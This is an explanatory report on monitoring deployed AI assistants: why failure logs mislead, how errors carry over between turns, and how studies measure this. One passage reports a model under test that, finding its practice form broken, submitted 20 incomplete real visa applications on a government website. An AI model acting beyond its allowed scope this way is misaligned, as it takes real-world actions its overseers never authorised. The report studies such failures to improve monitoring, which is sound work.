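# Detecting harm from deployed AI systems when users respond to them and failures depend on earlier outputs

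## Why do failure logs mislead, and what should a monitor estimate?

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system's behaviour and effects after it has entered real use. It complements pre-release tests, which use controlled conditions and cannot reproduce the full variety of real requests. A company that runs a chat assistant can find failures through automated detectors that flag suspicious conversations, thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, complaints to customer support, and transcripts that staff read. It records these failures in a log, and the number of entries per week is the easiest measure to obtain of how the product is doing.

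The weekly count of logged failures is hard to interpret because the assistant influences much of what goes into it. Users may correct a wrong answer, trust it, complain about it or leave, and their reaction affects what they ask next. The assistant also generates each reply from text that includes its earlier replies. A rise in the count may mean that the model has become worse, that users have stopped catching mistakes and so each mistake lasts longer, or that a redesigned complaint button attracts more clicks. An engineer would respond differently to each of these causes, but all three could produce the same count.

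### From a wrong answer to an entry in the log

In an invented example, a tenant pastes her lease into an assistant and asks how much notice she must give. The lease requires two months, but the assistant answers one month. That reply is a faulty output, meaning a response or action that breaks a stated standard (here, accuracy about the document), whether or not it hurts anyone.

She believes the reply and asks for a letter that ends the tenancy in one month. Her request and the transcript above it both contain the error. Together they form the prefix, which is the conversation or action history before the response being judged. The assistant drafts the letter with the wrong date, and a turn later it produces a moving budget that leaves out a month's rent. Weeks later, the landlord claims that rent. This is the harm, an adverse effect on a user or another person, which may follow a faulty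 output immediately, later or never.

Carry-over is the causal effect of an earlier output on later inputs, outputs, user actions or harms. In the tenant's case, it occurred through both the transcript and her own belief. If she had checked the lease and typed that the notice period was two months, the letter might have been right and the landlord would have had nothing to claim.

The same event can also produce different valid counts depending on how failures are recorded. A recorded failure is a faulty output or harm that someone noticed, logged and labelled as such. The tenant pressed no feedback button, the conversation ended politely and the bill came by post, so a log built on user feedback has no entry for the event. If she later writes to customer support, the log has one entry. A reviewer who reads the transcript would mark three faulty replies.

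In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw most of this chain as a causal graph for assistants with long-term memory. Each answer affects the user's next question, because people follow up on what they have just read, and it also affects the memory store that the assistant consults in the next round. The question and the memory store then both affect the next answer. The graph doesn't include harm or the record, so a monitor has to add arrows from answers and user actions to harm, and from all three to the record. In this larger graph, a single user reaction can affect both the conversation and the record. A correction, for example, gets the conversation back on course and alerts the company to the error, so when users stop making corrections, errors last longer and the company learns of fewer of them.

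Experiments such as those in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) edit an assistant's past replies and rerun the conversation. They confirm that, for some tasks and models, earlier replies in the transcript affect later ones. Because they hold the users' messages fixed, they don't measure how earlier replies affect later ones by changing what users write.

Performativity is the general term for a system's influence on the outcomes or data later used to evaluate it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, gives the example of a navigation system that recommends a route because it predicts a fast journey. Drivers follow the recommendation, the route fills up, and the prediction turns out wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) uses a hospital model that flags patients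 likely to return soon after discharge. Staff give those patients extra care and some of them stay well, so the predictions look mistaken in the cases where they helped. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish shifts caused by the deployment, like this one, from shifts with outside causes, such as an ageing population. An assistant's log contains both kinds of shift. Questions about leases may surge at the end of the academic year whatever the model does, while users may have stopped checking its answers because the answers looked reliable.

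### What practitioners told NIST

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what people who monitor AI systems find difficult. It draws on three workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025. One had 33 participants from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the largest had 157 participants from research, industry and evaluation firms. It also draws on a literature review, which began with 23 papers and grew to 87 as the team followed citations and took suggestions from attendees. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop remarks by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers into the same themes.

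The result is a list of six monitoring categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether the service stays available across its infrastructure. Human factors monitoring covers the interaction between people and the system. Security monitoring looks for vulnerabilities to attack and misuse, compliance monitoring looks for breaches of laws and standards, and large-scale impacts monitoring looks for wide downstream effects, including those on human flourishing. Rao and colleagues concede that the categories overlap. This matters in the tenant's case, where misplaced trust in a wrong notice period led to the loss of a month's rent. A team with a separate dashboard for each category could record the wrong notice period under functionality and never connect it with the misplaced trust, which belongs under human factors.

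Human factors produced the widest range of category-specific difficulties, headed by insufficient research on human-AI feedback loops. NIST's *New Report*, the web page that announced the document, also puts this gap first among category-specific gaps. Workshop participants wanted to know how users' interaction with a system changes the frequency of the unusual cases that monitors observe, and how to document changes in users' behaviour as they get used to it. One participant warned that users either ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy.

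The NIST document shows that practitioners think the loop between user and system is neglected, but it doesn't measure how much the loop distorts any particular count. NIST made no recordings, so the quotations come from notes, and the review included no papers released after June 2025. Newer work has begun to address the half of the problem that lies within the transcript. However, Li and colleagues replay old user messages, and Xiao and colleagues simulate users with another model, so neither study captures much of how real people adapt.

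### How a log departs from the faults

The largest available estimate of how many failures users leave unreported comes from *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026). The study used Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge model (an AI model that labels another system's outputs) to mark failures in 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT transcripts from 2023 and 2024. The judge marked failures in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was visible, and 9% were mixed. A monitor that relied on complaints, corrections and signs of frustration would therefore catch about one failure in eight.

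Most of the conversations behind the 79% figure contained a single user message, so the user had no later turn in which to object. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%. The labels come from a model, and although they had 94% agreement with those of a second model, GPT-5.4, both models could make the same mistakes. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. Failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most were still invisible, but no user saw the new answers, so the test provides little evidence about how people react to today's systems. The safer conclusion is that users' silence is weak evidence of success, even when they had a chance to object.

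Other channels also have gaps. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) describes feedback from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as plentiful but shallow, and too coarse to separate a safety problem from a matter of taste. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) observes that no single actor can see every possible indicator of harm, and that public databases such as the OECD's incident monitor find their cases through the news media. These databases can therefore miss harms such as the loss of a month's rent, which rarely make the news.

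Even when an event is fully observed, it can be unclear how many failures to count. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, and the department processed none of them. A log could record this as 20 faulty actions, one failure with a single origin, or no completed harm. The choice now has consequences outside the company because a White House task force responded by stating that developers must disclose incidents involving their models immediately.

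Companies also use failure counts to decide what engineers repair. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) advises teams to rank user-reported failures by frequency and business impact, and to attach the full record of the agent's steps to each report, which helps engineers find where the failure began. But ranking by frequency favours errors that users happen to notice and errors that recur many times within one conversation. An error like the tenant's, which looks plausible and surfaces weeks later, would rank near the bottom.

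### Four quantities behind one count

In *Position*, a paper addressed to governments, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop call for evidence that causally connects the use of AI to its impacts. A count of log entries doesn't provide that evidence, because it combines four quantities that are needed for different decisions.

Potential-outcome notation distinguishes them by describing what would happen under each of two courses of action. Let 1 stand for the system under study and 0 for a stated alternative, such as the previous version. H(1) and H(0) are the conversation prefixes that would arise under each. Y(1, H(1)) is the harm that would occur if system 1 replied in conversations it had shaped, and Y(1, H(0)) is the harm that would occur if it wrote the next reply in a conversation system 0 had shaped. Fₜ equals 1 when reply t is faulty, and Rₜ equals 1 when someone records a failure at that reply.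 P means probability, and E means the average over users.

| Quantity | In symbols | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded failures | Sum of Rₜ | How many staff to assign to complaints and reports |
| Fresh fault rate | P(Fₜ = 1, given sound replies so far) | Whether to look for a defect in how the model answers from a clean start |
| Direct effect | E[Y(1, H(0))] − E[Y(0, H(0))] | Whether system 1 should write the next reply in conversations as they now run |
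| Total effect | E[Y(1, H(1))] − E[Y(0, H(0))] | Whether to release, keep or withdraw system 1 |

Ignoring false alarms, the expected number of recorded failures is the number of faults multiplied by the share of them that someone notices and logs. Either factor can change without the other. The share logged depends on users' willingness to complain and on the review probability, which is the chance that anyone examines and labels a given interaction. A count that combines both factors is fine for planning the support team's week, because the team has to handle every entry regardless of what produced it.

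The fresh fault rate measures how often the model makes an error when it has made none earlier in the conversation. An analyst can estimate it from reviewed transcripts by dividing the number of first faults by the number of replies with no earlier fault. Easy conversations stay sound for longer, so they supply a disproportionate share of the late replies in this count. As a result, the rate can seem to fall from turn to turn even when the model's behavior stays the same. Comparing conversations on similar subjects and at the same turn reduces this problem.

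Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains the choice between direct and total effects with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with a headache tend to take aspirin, which may itself change the course of the disease or the strength of the drug. A decision-maker needs the drug's total effect to judge whether it benefits the population when people take aspirin as they now do. They need its direct effect at a stated level of aspirin to judge whether doctors should encourage or discourage aspirin during treatment. Users' corrections to an assistant are like the aspirin. A product manager deciding whether to ship a model needs to know its effect when users correct it as often as they would in practice. A designer considering a prompt that urges users to check the source needs to know how the model performs with and without a correction in the prefix.

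Pearl also distinguishes two versions of the direct effect. The controlled version fixes the intermediate variable at one value for everybody, for instance a prefix in which the user has just pointed out the error. The natural version, which the table uses, leaves it at whatever value it would have taken under the alternative. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) describes this as drawing the intermediate variable at random from its baseline distribution while the treatment changes. The paper also requires that an analyst be able to explain how anyone would carry out such an intervention. This is awkward in medicine because, as Pearl notes, it would require testing the same patients both with and without the drug. With software, an engineer can easily feed one stored prefix to both models and compare the replies, but the harm that would have followed the reply nobody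 received remains unknown.

The theory of performative prediction makes much the same distinction. Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish a model's expected loss on data shaped by a different model from its expected loss on data shaped by its own deployment. They call the second quantity performative risk. If the loss measures harm, the difference in performative risk between two models is the total effect. Scoring a new model on the old model's traffic gives only the direct effect, however large the sample.

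### A thousand conversations

An invented example shows how much the quantities can differ. A company examines 1,000 conversations of five turns each. A reply has a 2% chance of being faulty if it comes first or follows a sound reply, and a 60% chance if it follows a faulty one. All the conversations are equally difficult, so the entire increase from 2% to 60% is carry-over.

If pₜ is the probability of a fault at turn t, then the probability at the following turn is

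pₜ₊₁ = 0.02 × (1 − pₜ) + 0.60 × pₜ = 0.02 + 0.58 × pₜ.

Starting from p₁ = 0.02, the fault probability rises to 0.0316 at the second turn, about 0.0383 at the third, 0.0422 at the fourth and 0.0445 at the fifth. The five probabilities sum to 0.177 faults per conversation, or about 177 faults in 1,000 conversations. With independent turns, the total would be 5 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 100.

Now suppose that users stop correcting errors, and that an error recurs 40% of the time after a correction and 80% of the time without one. The average recurrence rate rises from the original 60%, when half the users corrected errors, to 80%, and the total rises to about 225.

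| Per 1,000 conversations | Independent turns | 60% after a fault | 80% after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults at turn 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Faults at turn 2 | 20 | 32 | 36 |
| Faults at turn 3 | 20 | 38 | 48 |
| Faults at turn 4 | 20 | 42 | 57 |
| Faults at turn 5 | 20 | 44 | 65 |
| All faults | 100 | 177 | 225 |
| Conversations with at least one fault | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Fresh fault rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |

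The count rises from 177 to 225 with the same model, though a manager who saw the increase would suspect a worse one. The number of conversations with at least one fault also stays the same, because a first fault always follows a clean prefix, and the chance of a fault after a clean prefix is still 2%. An analyst with complete labels could confirm this, since every column has 96 first faults among 4,804 replies with a clean prefix, or 2%. Only the average number of faults in an affected conversation changes, from about 1.8 to 2.3. Longer conversations would also raise the raw rate. At 60% persistence, faults make up 3.5% of replies over five turns and 4.1% over ten.

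The number of logged faults may even fall while the number of actual faults rises. Suppose the company records a fault only when the user corrects it. In the original situation, about 132 faults occur in the first four turns, after which the user still has a message to send. Half the users object, so the log holds about 66 entries. When users stop correcting the assistant, the log is empty, even though the assistant now produces over 25% more faults than before.

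Direct and total effects can diverge in the same way. Suppose a new version lowers the fresh fault rate from 2% to 1.8% and handles corrected and uncorrected errors exactly as the old one did, but its replies sound so confident that users no longer correct them. Suppose also that each fault counts as one unit of harm. When placed turn by turn into the old version's conversations, where half the users still object, the new version produces about 167 faults, compared with 177 for the old one, so its direct effect is a reduction of 10. When deployed, it produces about 203, so its total effect is an increase of more than 25. Relying on a test on stored conversations would therefore lead to a release that increases harm.

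A count of faulty replies can overstate or understate harm. Three wrong replies about one notice period cost the tenant one month's rent, while a single reply with the wrong dose of medicine may harm someone. Monitoring for release decisions therefore has to assess what happened to people.

### Finding the cause without excusing the system

Subtracting the 77 of 177 faults that stem from carry-over gives a failure rate of only 2%, which helps a developer diagnose the model but understates the harm the system causes. The system caused those 77 faults too, because none of them would have occurred if the assistant's earlier reply had been sound. The tenant's loss is just as large when the error reaches her through a letter she asked for.

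A system still contributes to harm that comes about through users' reactions. People who trust a fluent answer are reacting to the product, and the total effect includes their reactions because the choice to deploy causes them. A user's carelessness can matter to the separate question of who should pay. Some faults that follow another fault are also not due to carry-over. In the 60% case, about 79 faults come directly after another fault, and two or three of those would have occurred anyway at the ordinary 2% rate.

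The EU's AI Act also covers indirect harm. According to *AI popełniła poważny błąd*, a Polish legal-news article from Infor.pl, a serious incident under the Act can lead to death or serious injury directly or indirectly, and the indirect cases include an employee acting on a wrong output. Providers of high-risk systems must report an incident once they establish a causal link or find one reasonably likely, and reporting is not automatically an admission of liability. That duty may not cover a general chat assistant, but the same distinction between cause and blame applies to it. Longer causal chains are harder for such rules to capture. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticised the draft reporting guidelines for assuming that each incident comes from one system and one occurrence, which misses cumulative and cascading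 effects.

Diagnosis helps in choosing a repair. In the example, halving the fresh fault rate to 1% would cut the total from 177 to about 89, while halving the probability that a fault follows a fault, from 60% to 30%, would cut it to about 128. The first repair requires better answers when no fault precedes them. The second might come from a model that revisits its earlier claims, or from an interface that makes checking easier. If the total has just risen to 225 because users stopped objecting, reducing fresh faults would still help, but it would not get users to object again.

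Repeating an error is also a defect in the assistant. In the example, it repeats a mistake 40% of the time even after the user has supplied the correction, so the user isn't to blame for the repetition. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found the same tendency in simulated conversations with 15 language models, which guessed early, relied too heavily on the guess and failed to recover. Their performance averaged 39% lower than when they received the whole task at once. Li and colleagues tested newer models and found that the loss varies widely by task and model. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that language models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but can often fix an error when someone shows them where it is. This matters in the tenant's case because a system with that weakness needs its users to point out mistakes, so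 it becomes more dangerous as they learn to trust it.

For agents, which take actions such as sending messages or submitting forms, recovery depends on more than the next reply. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies failures between people and agents, lists "no effective repair" as a separate failure, in which affected users cannot undo the action, correct the outcome or obtain a meaningful remedy. If the tenant's assistant had emailed the letter itself and admitted the error a turn later, that reply would have been sound, but the landlord would still have had the notice. A monitor that scores only replies would wrongly record this as a recovery.

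## How much does one failure cause the next?

Suppose reviewers read a sample of conversations and find that faulty replies tend to come in clusters. Carry-over is one explanation: the first fault enters the transcript and makes the next more likely. Another is difficulty. Some tasks are hard for the assistant from start to finish, and some users phrase requests in ways it often misreads, so their conversations would collect many faults even if no reply influenced the next. (Reviewers who look harder at a conversation after finding one fault can also create apparent clusters.)

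The right repair depends on why failures cluster. If earlier faults carry over into later outputs, an engineer can prevent later faults by removing or correcting the first one. If the faults cluster because the tasks are hard, doing so won't prevent the later ones, and the assistant has to get better at those tasks.

### Clusters without causation

Differences in difficulty between conversations can alone look like carry-over. In an invented example, each reply has a 1% chance of being faulty in half of a company's conversations and a 9% chance in the other half. Replies within a conversation are independent, so no fault causes another. The table gives the expected numbers for the first two replies in 1,000 such conversations.

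| | Easy conversations | Hard conversations | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| First reply faulty | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Both replies faulty | 0.05 | 4.05 | 4.1 |
| First reply sound, second faulty | 4.95 | 40.95 | 45.9 |

A reply is faulty 8.2% of the time after a faulty reply (4.1 out of 50), compared with 4.8% after a sound one (45.9 out of 950). The gap arises because a faulty first reply makes it more likely that the conversation is a hard one. Hard conversations account for 90% of the faulty first replies and 48% of the sound ones. After two faults in a row the rate is 8.9%, since nearly all the conversations with two faults are hard. An analyst could easily mistake these three rates for evidence that errors build on each other.

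Sorting the conversations by difficulty would remove the illusion, but logs don't record difficulty, and subject and length are only partial substitutes. The timing of faults can also help distinguish carry-over from differences in difficulty. In the mixture, a faulty first reply predicts a faulty tenth reply as well as it predicts a faulty second one. Carry-over usually fades. In the earlier five-turn example, the chance of a fault is 60% one turn after a fault and 16% four turns after it. However, difficulty can also fade when the user moves on to an easier question.

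An experiment avoids the problem by controlling the earlier reply. If a researcher gives a model the same task with and without an error in the history, the difficulty is the same, so any consistent difference in the later replies comes from the history.

### Planting errors in the history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of experiment on a very simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Each model received a dictionary that matched five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but the chance that the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

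The scoring rule counts a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. A model that writes 40 when the total should be 38, and then adds 5 to get 45, has made one error even though both answers are wrong. The falling accuracy therefore can't come from old mistakes carried through the arithmetic. This measure would leave out the inherited error in the tenant's letter, which repeated the wrong notice period. The experiment covers only the part of carry-over in which old errors make new ones more likely.

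Accuracy could have fallen because the transcript was getting longer, or because the model was reacting to its own earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the transcript, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which they attribute to length. Accuracy fell further as they raised the share of errors while keeping the number of turns the same, an effect they call self-conditioning.

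Making models larger prevented only the decline in accuracy caused by length. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they still lost accuracy as the share of errors grew. Qwen3 thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trained them to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern in the transcript. Another is that the software removes their reasoning from earlier turns, so they work through each turn independently. Ordinary models still lost accuracy after earlier errors when prompted to reason step by step.

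The researchers also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work by reading annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that about 20% of the failures in GAIA (research questions that require tools), 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world) and 33% in WebShop (online shopping) resembled it. As with any log, these failures can't establish that earlier errors caused later ones, because nobody altered the runs to test this. An agent that repeats a useless action may be stuck because the task is hard.

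*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether difficulty explains the damage. The researchers planted wrong answers in conversations about multiple-choice questions. They drew each one at random from the incorrect options, so the choice of error didn't depend on what the model tended to get wrong. In three small open models, accuracy dropped by 10% to 42% after one planted mistake and by 24% to 62% after five. A model's initial accuracy on a question was only weakly correlated with its accuracy after the planted mistakes, although the researchers had expected accuracy to fall more on harder questions. The correlation generally weakened as the mistakes accumulated.

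The models also tended to repeat the same error they had seen. On a set of graduate-level science questions with ten planted mistakes, at least 75% of the wrong answers from each of seven open models matched the planted one. The set-up is harsher than ordinary use, though, because the user keeps asking the same question and never objects to the answer. The experiment shows that errors can cause more errors on questions a model could otherwise answer, but it didn't measure how often this happens in real traffic.

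### Removing one reply at a time

Planted errors also leave open how much damage a model's own replies do. Li and colleagues studied this in the kind of conversation that *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* introduced, in which a simulated user reveals a task piece by piece. Their method, Turn Surgery, starts from a finished conversation and has four steps:

1. Replace one assistant reply before the final one with the neutral placeholder "Acknowledged".
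2. Keep everything before that reply unchanged, and replay the user's later messages exactly as recorded.
3. Have the same model write all its later replies again.
4. Score the new final answer and subtract the original score.

They repeated the procedure for each earlier reply, so one conversation produced several edited versions, or branches.

The sample came from conversations in which the model did clearly worse than when it received the whole task at once. Five models attempted 627 tasks each, which produced 977 such conversations. On tasks marked right or wrong, the model had to fail in conversation after succeeding with the whole task, and on tasks with graded scores it had to score at least 0.10 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Before seeing any results, the researchers selected up to eight of these conversations for each combination of model and task type. This gave them 237 conversations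 and 1,440 valid branches.

Replacing a reply raised the final score by 0.148 on average (95% confidence interval 0.116 to 0.180). At least one replacement improved the outcome in 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%). When each conversation counted equally, 57.6% of replacements left the score unchanged, 31.5% raised it and 10.8% lowered it. The distance between a reply and the final request had almost no correlation with the reply's effect, so a monitor couldn't find the damaging reply by checking only the most recent ones.

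These effects probably look larger than they would in general use because the researchers selected failed conversations. In tasks marked right or wrong, the original score was 0, so a rerun could only equal or beat it, and each conversation had about six reruns on average. In 76 of these 157 conversations (48.4%), at least one replacement turned failure into success, but chance variation between runs may account for some of these reversals. For 60 conversations, the researchers ran the replacement with the largest effect twice more. In 17 of them, the three runs differed in whether the replacement helped, harmed or did nothing.

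A broader test that included successful conversations found a much smaller effect. Replacing all the earlier replies at once with a short placeholder in 2,973 conversations raised the average score by only 0.027. On the tasks marked right or wrong, 303 of 595 failures became successes, while 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. The score rose by 0.223 on tasks that involve calling software functions but fell by 0.133 on coding, where the earlier replies may have contained useful work. Shorter transcripts don't explain the gains, because in a subset of 264 conversations, repeating the placeholder to match the length of the original replies improved scores almost as much as using the short one (0.068 compared with 0.069).

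The placeholder also removes everything in a reply, right or wrong. Turn Surgery therefore measures the influence of past replies in general. To measure how much faults cause later faults, a researcher would have to identify the faulty replies and replace them with correct ones.

Another limitation is that the user's messages stay fixed. In the tenant's conversation, Turn Surgery would replace the wrong notice period with "Acknowledged" and replay her next message, which asks for a letter that ends the tenancy in one month. The new letter would probably contain the same wrong date, so the method would find no effect even though the first reply caused the whole chain. If the assistant had really answered "Acknowledged", she would probably have asked her question again. Li and colleagues note that a real user might have written something different, and they limit their causal claims to the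 recorded messages.

### Tracing a failure to its source

The highest estimate of how many failures begin in earlier replies comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, who traced 70% to 90% of errors in multi-turn conversations to previous responses. They collected conversations with wrong final answers and kept only those in which the model was more than 70% accurate when it received the full information at once. This filter removes tasks that are simply too hard for the model. GPT-4o then read each conversation and assigned the failure to one of three causes:

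- **Propagated error:** an earlier reply was wrong, and the final answer inherited the error.
- **Misleading context:** earlier replies looked correct but created a confusing or contradictory basis for what followed.
- **Local reasoning failure:** the earlier replies were generally good, and the model went wrong in the final turn.

The 70% to 90% figure combines propagated errors with misleading context. Chen and colleagues attribute both to what they call contextual inertia, a model's tendency to stick to its previous reasoning even after the user supplies new or corrected information. GPT-4o rated how closely each final answer resembled the previous reply. The ratings were about as high for conversations that ended badly as for those that ended well, which suggests that the models kept good and bad reasoning alike.

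These percentages are a judge model's assessments of causes, which nobody tested by changing the earlier replies to see whether the final answer would improve. They include earlier replies that looked correct, so they overstate how often one fault causes another. The test conversations also make early errors likely. In some, the user gives the facts one at a time. In others, the user starts with wrong facts and corrects them later, so the first answer will usually be wrong however capable the model is.

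A training experiment in the same work provides stronger evidence. The method rewards a model for ending a conversation with the kind of answer it would give if it had all the information in one message. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on maths problems spread over several turns rose from 44% to 65%, while accuracy on problems in a single message fell from 78% to 75%. The model hadn't become better at maths, so the gain must have come from handling the conversation better.

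Finding the step that caused a failure, known as error localisation, is harder than estimating how many failures began early. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* presents Loci, a method for cases where an assistant has misunderstood what the user wants. Suppose an assistant has recorded that a traveller wants to leave before 6 p.m. with no stopovers, and the traveller rejects the flight it proposes. Loci assigns probabilities to the flights the traveller might want, such as 60% to nonstop evening flights, 30% to daytime flights with a stopover and 10% to evening flights with a stopover. The recorded departure time is wrong if the traveller wants any evening flight, so its error score is 70%. The no-stopover record has a score of 40%. The scores add up to more than 100% because both records may be wrong. The assistant then deletes records with high scores, asks the user about those with middling scores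 and keeps those with low scores.

In controlled tests with planted errors and a limited set of possible answers, Loci ranked a wrong record first in 74.4% of failed conversations at the highest error rate, compared with 62.8% for the strongest alternative. In the remaining quarter or so, it ranked a sound record first. The method was more successful at repair. In free-form conversations, it reduced the extra turns needed after a failure by 46% to 79% relative to the strongest alternative. But Loci starts only when a user rejects a proposal, so it would not have started in the tenant's case, because she accepted every answer.

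### Does flagging an error remove its influence?

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested whether a model can disregard an error once someone has identified it. They gave 11 reasoning models the same problems with and without one or two incorrect draft solutions. When a draft was included, the prompt told the model to check it step by step and then write a correct solution. Because the problems were the same, their difficulty can't explain the difference in accuracy.

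For most of the open models, reading one or two wrong drafts reduced accuracy on competition maths by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Some models lost far more. For example, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18% on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, after reading one wrong draft. GPT-5 barely changed on those problems and fell from 88% to 82% on the 2025 set. The two sets contained only 10 and 13 problems, with 16 attempts at each, so they provide limited evidence about the strongest models.

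The drafts also influenced the structure of the new solutions. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24, and a program can represent solutions as trees and compare them. Solutions that the models wrote after reading a wrong draft were closer in structure to that draft than solutions they wrote without one. Cheng and colleagues call this pull towards an earlier error "contextual drag".

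They then changed the prompt to say that the draft was incorrect and to warn against copying its answer. Accuracy still fell substantially on every benchmark they reported except MMLU, which mainly tests knowledge. They also analysed separately the runs in which the model itself had correctly labelled the draft as incorrect. In these runs, two OpenReasoning-Nemotron models regained much of their accuracy and sometimes did better than with no draft, but GPT-OSS-20B scored only 28.5% on the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 52% without a draft. These results may overstate how much recognising the error helps, because a model is probably more likely to spot errors in problems it understands well.

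The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B to start again from scratch after it found an error in a draft. This raised its accuracy with wrong drafts from 17.5% to 40.6% on the 2024 problems, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on the 2025 problems. The training also made the model worse at using correct drafts.

In the maths test, one wrong draft reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-32B in thinking mode from 65% to 41%, whereas Qwen3 thinking models were unaffected by their past errors in the addition task. The difference between the tasks probably explains the different results. The reasoning that Sinha and colleagues inspected in the addition task did not refer back to previous answers, but the prompt in the maths test required the model to work through the wrong draft. Deployed assistants often have to reread their own work because users ask them to extend a letter or repair a piece of code, so the addition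 result is weak evidence that their earlier errors won't lead to new ones.

Correcting a fault doesn't remove it from the transcript, so replies that follow a corrected fault still don't belong in the fresh fault rate, which covers only replies with no earlier fault. Comparing fault rates after corrected and uncorrected faults would help show whether corrections work, but the rates could also differ because the conversations users correct may be easier or harder than the others.

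### What should count as one failure?

When faults cluster, whether through carry-over or difficulty, a set of replies contains less information than the same number of independent replies would. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of replies in each group and ρ is the correlation between faults in two replies from the same group. Dividing the number of replies by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent replies.

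In the mixture of easy and hard conversations, ρ is about 0.034. With five replies per conversation, the design effect is 1.13, so 5,000 replies give as much information as about 4,400 independent ones. If the difficulty comes from the users, and 50 users have 20 conversations each, then each user's group contains 100 replies. The design effect rises to 4.3, and the 5,000 replies give only as much information as about 1,150 independent ones. The margin of error around the 5% fault rate grows from 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points. An analyst who ignored the grouping would often mistake ordinary variation for a change in the system.

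The analyst should calculate uncertainty from the largest unit within which faults are likely to be related. Li and colleagues did so by resampling whole conversations, together with all their branches. The choice of unit also changed their estimate of Turn Surgery's average effect, which was 0.148 when each conversation had equal weight and 0.110 when each branch did, because conversations with more replies supplied more branches and so counted more.

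The best unit for reporting failures depends on the decision the report will inform. Suppose an update makes an assistant misread a common lease clause. Over a month, 40 tenants ask about the clause, ten of them ask twice, in separate conversations, and each conversation contains three faulty replies.

| Unit | Count | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 150 faulty replies | Finding where faults start and how long they last | Rises with carry-over and longer conversations |
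| Conversation | 50 | Estimating how often a session goes wrong | Gives one small slip the same weight as ten serious faults |
| User | 40 | Finding out how many people may need help | Hides repeated failures that affect the same person |
| Incident | 1 | Investigating a shared cause | Hides the number of people affected |

Turns, conversations and users are fairly easy to identify in a log, although one person may have several accounts. Grouping events into an incident requires judging that they share a cause, and that judgement may change during the investigation. If engineers later find that half the tenants received wrong answers because of a separate fault in how the assistant reads scanned documents, the one incident becomes two, but the counts of turns, conversations and users stay the same.

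When agents communicate, one agent's output becomes part of another's prefix, so failures in different conversations can depend on each other. *Contextual Drag* offers some evidence that errors can pass between models in this way. The wrong drafts for each task came from three of the open models, so most of the models in the test were reading another model's mistake. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 communicating agents took part in a single incident that July. Counting this as 700 independent failures would greatly exaggerate the evidence about how often one agent fails alone, but counting it only as one would hide its scale. If a log stores separate identifiers for the reply, conversation, user, agent and incident, analysts can record one incident with 700 participants and regroup the events if their view of the cause changes.

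## What do users' reactions reveal and conceal?

A company learns about many of its AI assistant's failures from users, who may rate a reply, correct it, rephrase the request, become frustrated, keep using the assistant or leave. A single satisfaction score would mix these reactions, even though some require more knowledge than others. Users can correct a reply only if they know or suspect the right answer, but they can rate it without knowing whether it is true.

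### Why reports can stay flat while harm rises

A user reports a harm only after noticing it, connecting it with the assistant and deciding to tell the company. The expected number of reports is therefore

reports = H × n × r,

where H is the number of harms, n is the share that users notice and connect with the assistant, and r is the share of those that they report. In the invented example below, harms double, the share that users notice halves, and the number of reports stays the same.

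| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harms (H) | 1,000 | 2,000 |
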